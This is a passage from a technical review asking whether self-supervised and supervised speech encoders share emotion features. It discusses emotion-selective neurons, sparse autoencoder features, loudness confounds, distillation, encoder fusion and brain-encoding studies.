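rate = neuron's average + language + emotion + (language × emotion) + noise

The "emotion" term covers effects that are the same in all languages, and the "language × emotion" term covers effects specific to one emotion in one language, such as anger in Polish. Among the most emotion-selective neurons, the "emotion" term accounted for between 30 percent (Qwen2.5-Omni) and 59 percent (MiniCPM-o) of the emotion-related variation across the four models.

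The shared part also affects performance. The researchers combined evidence from all eight languages to choose neurons, then switched those neurons off in four other languages. In Kimi-Audio, performance on the target emotion fell 19.3 points more than on the other emotions, compared with 15.0 points for the best set chosen from a single language. The figures were 9.9 and 5.6 in Audio Flamingo 3, and nearly equal in MiniCPM-o.

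Each language had only one corpus, so the differences between languages also reflect differences in speakers, microphones and acting. Zhao, Koehn and colleagues found that speech type (acted or natural) predicted which corpora had similar activation patterns at least as well as language relatedness did. Comparing two corpora in the same language would show how much of the mismatch comes from the recordings alone.

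All of these overlaps are between languages within one model, so they don't directly show whether Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio have the same emotion neurons, let alone whether HuBERT and WavLM do. They do suggest that such a comparison should use the same corpus for both models. If the neurons that count as "anger neurons" change this much with the corpus, researchers who select emotion features in HuBERT on one corpus and in WavLM on another will find few matches even if the encoders are very similar.

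### Sparse features for emotion

Researchers have also found emotion features with sparse autoencoders, though again inside language models. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) applied them to speech synthesizers that use a language model to plan the speech. Emotion was spread over several features, but changing a few was enough to alter the emotion of the output. Changing more features improved anger and sadness more than happiness.

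No two emotions shared any of their top six features. This is compatible with a common emotion basis, because a basis can have a separate feature for each emotion and still be common to all encoders.

The selection rule also makes overlap unlikely, because the study ranked features by how selective they are for an emotion. A feature that is active for every excited voice, angry or happy, would probably rank low for both emotions and drop out. The gap rule for neurons is stricter and allows each neuron to score for only one emotion. Both methods are therefore badly suited to finding a general arousal feature, which may be the one encoders are most likely to share. Even without these rules, two sets of six features drawn at random from a dictionary of 6,000 would share a member less than 1 percent of the time.

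Peng and Nuchged trained sparse autoencoders on a late layer of the language model in each of their four systems and ranked the features by estimated effect on the answer, without requiring them to be selective. Between 33 and 102 features, never more than 0.5 percent of the dictionary, accounted for 95 percent of the total effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, pushing these features toward their typical values for anger raised the share of angry clips that the model recognized in one corpus from 17 to 100 percent. A related intervention, which pushed the whole activation vector toward anger, also made the model label some neutral clips angry, so this kind of change biases the answer more than it improves recognition.

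They then compared the three most influential features in each case with simple measurements of pitch, duration and energy (the physical counterpart of loudness). On acted speech, the top features in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 had correlations of 0.51 to 0.73 with energy. On VESUS, the strongest correlations were 0.51 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.49 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. In Phi-4-multimodal, the only one of the four without a Whisper-type encoder, no feature had a correlation above 0.29 with any measurement. Its encoder also did poorly on emotion in VESUS, which may explain the low correlations.

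Features that follow loudness appear in three systems that contain some form of Whisper, but not in the one that doesn't. This is weak evidence for anything common to speech encoders in general. Peng and Nuchged also did not correct for the number of correlations they tried, so the highest values are probably somewhat inflated.

### Loudness as a rival explanation

If the angry recordings are also the loudest, matching "anger features" in HuBERT and WavLM may only detect loudness, which even an untrained encoder could do.

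Partial correlation gives a first check. It estimates how strongly two features would still correlate if loudness were constant. Let x and y be the activations of the two features, averaged over each clip, and z its loudness:

r(x, y without z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) · r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

If the features have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.8 with loudness, the result is

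(0.7 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

The raw correlation looks like a good match, with the features sharing 49 percent of their variation. After the correction, they share only 3 percent of the remaining variation. Two features that each have a correlation of 0.8 with loudness must have a correlation of at least 0.28 with each other, whatever else they respond to.

The features Peng and Nuchged found make this worry realistic. If two encoders each had a feature with a correlation of 0.73 with energy, loudness alone would produce a correlation of 0.53 between the two features. With a matching threshold of 0.5, they would count as the same emotion feature.

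Partial correlation removes only a linear relationship, but a sparse feature is often zero until some threshold and then rises, so two features that both switch on above a certain loudness can still correlate after the correction. Comparing only clips of about equal loudness avoids this problem. Pitch, speaking rate and roughness of the voice need the same treatment, and hand-designed sets of acoustic measurements could serve as a list of things to control for. *ParaLBench* (2024), a benchmark for emotion and related tasks, includes one such set, eGeMAPS, alongside the encoders.

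Controlling for too much can also remove some of the emotion. For example, loudness is part of how people express anger. Features that still match after controlling for loudness have more than loudness in common, but if the match disappears, the encoders may still share an anger feature that these recordings can't distinguish from loudness. RAVDESS could help, because its actors performed every emotion except neutral at two intensities. A feature for anger should respond more to mild anger than to intense fear, while a feature for loudness or arousal might do the opposite.

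Peng and Nuchged compared happy with sad speech and angry with neutral speech. Each pair contrasts a high-arousal emotion with a low-arousal one, so a single arousal feature could separate both pairs. Comparing anger with happiness would be a much harder test, because both are high-arousal.

Speakers and wording can produce false matches too. If most of the convincing angry clips come from one actor, a feature for his voice will look like an anger feature in both encoders. A feature for the word "no" will also look like one if angry people in the corpus often say it. VESUS is better than most corpora in both respects, since ten actors each spoke more than 250 neutral phrases in every emotion. The matches could be tested directly by training sparse autoencoders on general speech, matching their features on VESUS, and checking the matches on actors whose clips weren't used to choose them. If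 the matches are real, removing each pair should impair recognition of the same emotion in both encoders, even among clips of equal loudness. Acted speech would remain a problem, because actors may exaggerate cues that are weak or absent in everyday speech.

### Arousal in the voice, valence in the words

Arousal is largely audible in the voice. Geng and colleagues found that pitch in their Chinese, German and English recordings was on average 4.8 semitones higher in angry speech than in neutral speech, and 4.6 higher in happy speech. Sad speech didn't differ significantly from neutral speech in pitch. So pitch separates excited from unexcited speech but hardly distinguishes anger from happiness. The classifier that Geng and colleagues trained on German also confused these two emotions in Chinese recordings more often than the listeners did.

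Even the arousal cues were weaker in natural speech. Emotion had no significant effect on average pitch in the improvised English recordings, but it had a clear effect in the acted Chinese and German recordings. Encoders may therefore agree more when compared on acted speech than on conversations.

Valence depends more on what people say. "That's wonderful" and "that's terrible" can have much the same pitch and loudness, but a listener can tell from the words which is pleasant. An encoder could pick up valence the same way if it has learned something about word meaning. Otherwise, it would have to rely on subtler cues in the voice.

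Peng and colleagues built TWIN-SER, a corpus in which the words and the tone of voice convey conflicting emotions. A language model wrote 378 lines, such as congratulations from a resentful loser, a speech synthesizer spoke them in the contradictory tone, and twelve people checked the results. HuBERT's accuracy was 80.1 percent on ESD but 32.9 percent on TWIN-SER. Peng and colleagues conclude that the encoders mix up tone and meaning, and that models such as Whisper rely more on the literal words.

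Their other results cast doubt on this. On Emo-Emilia, which has no deliberate conflict, HuBERT scored 34.4 percent, WavLM 35.6 and Whisper 50.5, each within about three points of its score on TWIN-SER, so most of the drop could come from unfamiliar recordings. Whisper, which supposedly relies on the words, did best of the four encoders when the words were misleading. Peng and colleagues also suggest that the high scores on RAVDESS and ESD depend on the words. This can't be right for RAVDESS, where actors say the same neutral sentences in every emotion, or for the English half of ESD, where speakers repeat the same 350 sentences.

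Researchers could still use TWIN-SER to answer the question, because every line has one label for the tone and another for the words. They could count how often each encoder's wrong answers match the label for the words, and check whether HuBERT and Whisper make these errors on the same lines.

If valence comes mainly from words, encoders should share arousal features more often than valence features. Loudness and pitch are easy to decode from the early layers, where encoders are most alike. Word meaning peaks at different depths in different encoders, and MERT may have little of it, so valence features are harder to look for. Corpora with fixed, neutral wording rule out false matches caused by words, but they also remove the words that a valence feature may need to activate.

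## Evidence from distillation, feature fusion and brain recordings

Few studies compare features directly, especially for emotion. But researchers have trained networks to imitate several encoders, fed the features of two encoders into one classifier, and used encoders to predict brain activity. These experiments give some evidence of how much speech encoders share, though less than it first seems.

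### One student with several teachers

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the vectors of existing networks (its teachers). *DistilHuBERT* (2021) introduced a common method. Its student has one shared representation, and small separate networks called prediction heads turn it into the vectors of HuBERT's layers 4, 8 and 12.

Chang, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *USAD*, used two teachers: WavLM Base+ and ATST-Frame, an encoder trained on general sounds. Their student starts from random values and learns from a mix of speech, sound and music. At layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of the 12-layer version, one head predicts WavLM's vector and another predicts ATST's. The loss for one frame, one layer and one teacher is

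‖ẑ − z‖₁ / D − log σ(cos(ẑ, z))

where z is the teacher's vector, ẑ is the head's prediction and D is the length of the vector. The first term is the average absolute error. The second penalizes a wrong direction, with σ turning the cosine into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average over frames, layers and teachers.

The student kept most of both teachers' abilities:

| Model | Phone errors | Speaker accuracy | Emotion accuracy | Sound tagging score |
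|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base+ (teacher) | 3.9% | 89.4% | 68.7% | 24.0 |
| ATST-Frame (teacher) | 20.4% | 69.8% | 64.4% | 39.0 |
| USAD Base | 5.1% | 88.6% | 68.0% | 35.7 |
| USAD Large | 4.0% | 91.2% | 68.4% | 37.4 |

George, P E and colleagues (2026) ran an outside comparison of USAD Base and HuBERT Base in *JASPER*, while evaluating their own encoder. USAD was better at recognizing emotion (70.6 percent against 68.3) but much worse at identifying speakers (69.9 against 86.7).

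Even a perfect student wouldn't prove that its teachers share features, because each head can use a different part of the student's vector. Suppose one teacher's vectors vary along r₁ directions and the other's along r₂, and s of these directions carry the same information in both. With linear heads, the student needs

r₁ + r₂ − s

directions. If each teacher needs 300, a student with 768 numbers per frame has room for both even if s is zero. USAD's heads are non-linear, so its student is even less constrained.

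Comparing students of one teacher with students of two is more informative. Chang and colleagues trained small students with 24 million parameters for this comparison. A student of WavLM alone made 7.9 percent phone errors, and a student of ATST alone scored 34.8 on sound tagging. A student of both did worse on both tasks, with 8.7 percent phone errors and a tagging score of 30.6. If the two teachers had required the same features, adding the second should have barely hurt performance. However, some of the drop may come from dividing a fixed amount of training between two targets.

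Another possible cause is that teachers give poor targets for audio they weren't trained on. *USAD 2.0* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three teachers: WavLM, ATST-Frame and the music encoder MuQ. When all three had equal weight, a small student had a phone error rate of 13.3 percent. The rate fell to 8.7 percent when the teacher that matched the type of audio got ten times the weight of each of the others. So part of the apparent conflict between encoders may arise only on unfamiliar audio. MuQ did contribute something the other two didn't, because without it the student's accuracy at naming the pitch of musical notes dropped from 70.3 to 49.1 percent.

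In a second stage, the student learned from the final layers of two supervised encoders, Whisper large-v3 and the encoder of Audio Flamingo 3. One test connects a frozen encoder to a language model that transcribes speech and describes sounds. On this test, the second stage raised the Large student's score from 0.473 to 0.580, and a student with a billion parameters reached 0.624. The two supervised teachers used side by side scored 0.685, so even the largest student lost some of their useful information. The Large student showed no such loss after the first stage, when its 0.473 slightly exceeded the 0.462 of the three self-supervised teachers used side by side.

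HuBERT and MERT make a more relevant pair, since the direct comparisons have little to say about them. Wei, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Distillation from Speech and Music Representation Models*, distilled them into students with only two Transformer layers:

| Model | Word errors | Speaker accuracy | Emotion accuracy | Singer accuracy | Pitch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 6.4% | 81.4% | 64.9% | 81.5% | 70.0% |
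| MERT | 23.6% | 29.5% | 55.2% | 85.7% | 91.3% |
| Student of HuBERT | 13.2% | 71.5% | 64.9% | 80.5% | 21.0% |
| Student of MERT | 23.2% | 33.4% | 59.5% | 85.6% | 89.9% |
| Student of both | 14.7% | 69.3% | 61.9% | 84.3% | 87.6% |

The joint student has more than twice HuBERT's word error rate, but most of that increase comes from its small size, since the student distilled from HuBERT alone does nearly as badly. Adding MERT raised the word error rate by another 1.5 points and worsened the speaker score by about 2 points and the emotion score by about 3.

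In a related comparison, Wei and colleagues raised MERT's weight in the loss from 0.1 to 1 and kept HuBERT's at 1. Pitch accuracy rose from 81.8 to 89.4 percent, but speaker accuracy fell from 69.0 to 58.7 percent. The two teachers' targets evidently competed for capacity in this small network, so they can't be fully redundant. But the scores don't show how many features differ, and the student started from HuBERT's parameters, which may have made HuBERT's features easier to keep.

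Ritter-Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling a speech and music encoder with task arithmetic*, averaged the weights of HuBERT and MERT. The averaged model had a word error rate of 37.4 percent and identified only 5.9 percent of speakers, far worse than either original. They conclude that the two networks are far apart in weight space. But averaging would also fail if the networks had identical features and only ordered their neurons differently, because it would mix unrelated neurons, so this result doesn't show that the features differ.

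### Combining two encoders

Fusion experiments test claim 1, because if two encoders contained the same usable information, a classifier given both should do no better than one given only the better of the two. The usual method is to concatenate the two encoders' vectors, which roughly doubles the size of the classifier's input.

Duret, Rouvier and Estève (2024), in *MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024*, fine-tuned WavLM Large to recognize eight emotions in podcasts, first alone and then together with a second encoder, which the paper calls wav2vec 2.0 in one place and HuBERT in another. The table gives their macro-F1, the average across emotions of a score that combines precision and recall. It also includes pairs from the two distillation studies, by Chang, Bhati and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, and a speech recognition result from *Speech Encoder Fusion for LLM-based Automatic Speech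 Recognition* (2026), which paired Whisper with a Dutch encoder called NeLF.

| Task | One encoder | Other encoder | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in podcasts (macro-F1) | WavLM: 0.319 | HuBERT: 0.31, or wav2vec 2.0: 0.29 | 0.318 |
| Emotion in acted speech | WavLM: 76.6% | ATST: 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Emotion, distilled encoders | HuBERT: 64.9% | MERT: 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Singer identity, distilled encoders | HuBERT: 80.5% | MERT: 85.6% | 90.3% |
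| Language identification | WavLM: 73.8% | ATST: 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Dutch word errors, clean test set | Whisper: 8.3% | NeLF: 7.5% | 6.8% |

In English, adding a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 reduced Whisper's word error rate from 3.2 to 2.8 percent on the clean test set and from 6.4 to 5.5 percent on the other.

The missing gain in the podcast result is only weak evidence that WavLM and its close relatives hold the same information about emotion. Extra input can make a classifier harder to train, and this could hide a real difference between encoders. In language identification, adding ATST to WavLM lowered the score from 73.8 to 69.4 percent, even though the classifier could have ignored ATST's half of the input and kept WavLM's score. In *Revisiting SSL for sound event detection* (2025), combining all the encoders gave the worst result of any combination tested.

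Not all emotion results agree, either. *HYFuse* (2025) reports that combining wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT worked better than using either alone. Its best pair was wav2vec 2.0 with SoundStream, an audio compressor, although compressors did poorly on their own. So a weak encoder can still add information that a strong one lacks.

A gain from combining two encoders is easier to interpret than no gain, but related encoders can also produce one. *Beyond Classification* (2025) used Whisper large-v3 for both encoders of a two-encoder system, one for general speech tasks and one for emotion, and found that this could beat a single encoder. *USAD 2.0* reports a large gain from combining Whisper Large with the encoder of Audio Flamingo 3, which began as a copy of Whisper Large and then received further training on transcription and captions. Together they scored 0.685 on the transcription and description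 test, while the best single encoder of that size scored 0.457.

The gain from combining encoders also depends on the form of the vectors being combined. *Mind the Shift* (2026) combined encoders to recognize children's speech. With one hour of training data, replacing HuBERT's fine-tuned vectors with the change that fine-tuning had made to them reduced word errors by 10 percent relative to ordinary fusion of the same encoders.

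A fairer test would compare HuBERT paired with Whisper to HuBERT paired with a second HuBERT trained from different random initial weights, keeping the classifier's input equally wide. Only the gain from Whisper beyond that from the second HuBERT would then count as a difference between the training recipes.

*Unifying Model and Layer Fusion for Speech Foundation Models* (2025) compares several pairs of encoders and finds that combining Whisper with a self-supervised encoder often worked better than combining self-supervised encoders with each other. The exception was LibriSpeech, which most of the self-supervised encoders had trained on and where Whisper alone did much worse. The paper suggests that combinations with Whisper often worked better because self-supervised encoders have similar training objectives and so learn similar representations. That fits the small number of sparse features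 that match between HuBERT and Whisper, but Whisper's different training data could explain the fusion results equally well.

### Predicting brain responses

Brain studies compare encoders through a third system, a listener's brain. Researchers play a recording to a person and to an encoder, then look for a weighted sum of the encoder's numbers that predicts the response at each electrode:

y ≈ Xβ

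Here each row of X is the encoder's vector at one moment, y is the response at those moments and β holds the weights. The researchers fit the weights on one part of the recording and test them on another. The score is the correlation r between the predicted and the real response. Two encoders that predict the brain equally well don't necessarily process speech in the same way.

Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, tested this interpretation with Whisper Large, HuBERT X-Large and WavLM Large. The data came from nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast with electrodes on or in the brain. At their best layers, the three encoders had almost the same average correlation, 0.073 for Whisper and WavLM and 0.069 for HuBERT. These averages are low because most of the 1,268 electrodes lie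 outside the areas that respond to speech. At the best electrodes, the correlation reached about 0.7.

Shimizu and colleagues then asked how much of this an ordinary description of the speech could predict. They described each moment by its spectrogram, patterns of change in the spectrogram, whether anyone was speaking, the phonemes, the grammar and the meaning of the words. For meaning, GPT-4 answered 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it involved a physical action. The overlap between an encoder E and this description F is

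shared = R²(E) + R²(F) − R²(E and F together)

where R² is the share of the variation in the brain response that a model explains. If E explains 10 percent, F explains 9 and both together explain 11, they share 8 points, or 80 percent of what E explains.

The description accounted for more than 95 percent of what the earliest layers explained and more than 75 percent of what the latest layers explained. Whisper and HuBERT may therefore score similarly only because both encode loudness, phonemes and other familiar properties of speech, which they could do with quite different features.

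*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) found a similar overlap between Whisper and a hand-written set of audio features. Of everything the two together explained in one patient's test recording, 69 percent could be explained by either one, 25 percent only by Whisper and 6 percent only by the features. The features therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of what Whisper explained.

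The breakdown also shows differences between the encoders that are not visible in the overall scores. Shimizu and colleagues measured how much of the spectrogram's contribution to predicting brain responses each encoder could replace. In HuBERT this share fell from 90 percent at the bottom of the network to a minimum of 61 percent, while in WavLM it fell only from 80 to 73 percent. For phonemes, all three encoders could replace about 95 percent of the contribution in their middle and late layers. So the encoders are most alike in the phonetic information that helps predict these responses, and less alike in the fine detail of the sound.

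The same study includes a fusion test with the kind of control that the classification studies need. Besides pairing two encoders, Shimizu and colleagues paired each encoder's best layer with its own layer 0:

| Encoder | Best layer | With its own layer 0 | With another encoder | With the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| HuBERT | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
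| WavLM | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.085 |

For Whisper and WavLM, adding a second encoder improved predictions of the brain response no more than adding another layer of the same encoder. HuBERT gained more from a second encoder, but only by 0.003. Adding the description helped all three much more, although it added about as many numbers as a second encoder did. This is fairly good evidence that the three encoders predict largely the same part of the brain response.

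But the brain response reflects only some of what an encoder represents. If WavLM and Whisper differ in a feature that these electrodes don't pick up, the test can't detect the difference. Half an hour of one podcast is also little data for finding small differences.

The prediction method matters too. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues, 2026) used the same recordings with a smaller Whisper model and a small recurrent network instead of a weighted sum. The recurrent network predicted the responses better than linear methods that used the same Whisper vectors. The middle layers worked best, whereas Shimizu and colleagues got their best result for Whisper from the last layer. This difference could come from the model size or the method, since both changed. Two encoders that look alike under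 a weighted sum might therefore look different under another method.

### Joining the layers of two encoders

A more direct test would run a sound through the lower layers of one encoder, convert the result with a learned map, and pass it to the upper layers of another:

output = upper layers of B ( T · lower layers of A (sound) )

Both encoders stay frozen, and training adjusts only the map T. If the output is still useful, A's vectors contain the information B's upper layers need, in a form that T can translate. Researchers call this method stitching. According to *NinaXander* (2026), Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it to compare image-recognition networks. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) applied it to language models and found that the weaker model, usually the smaller one, limited the combined model's performance.

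Nobody seems to have published such a test for two speech encoders. wav2vec 2.0 Base and HuBERT Base would be the easiest pair, since both produce vectors of the same length at the same rate. A researcher could use a map to feed the output of wav2vec 2.0's layer 6 into HuBERT's layer 7, then measure the word error rate of a recognizer built on HuBERT's output. Replacing wav2vec 2.0 with a second HuBERT run and with an untrained network would provide the seed and random-network baselines.

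Success would support claim 2, a match up to a linear map, more than claim 3, because T can mix all of wav2vec 2.0's features to produce each of HuBERT's. A map trained to reduce word errors might also activate HuBERT's upper layers in ways that its own lower layers never do. Training T to reproduce HuBERT's own layer 6 vectors, and using the recognizer only as a test, would avoid this.
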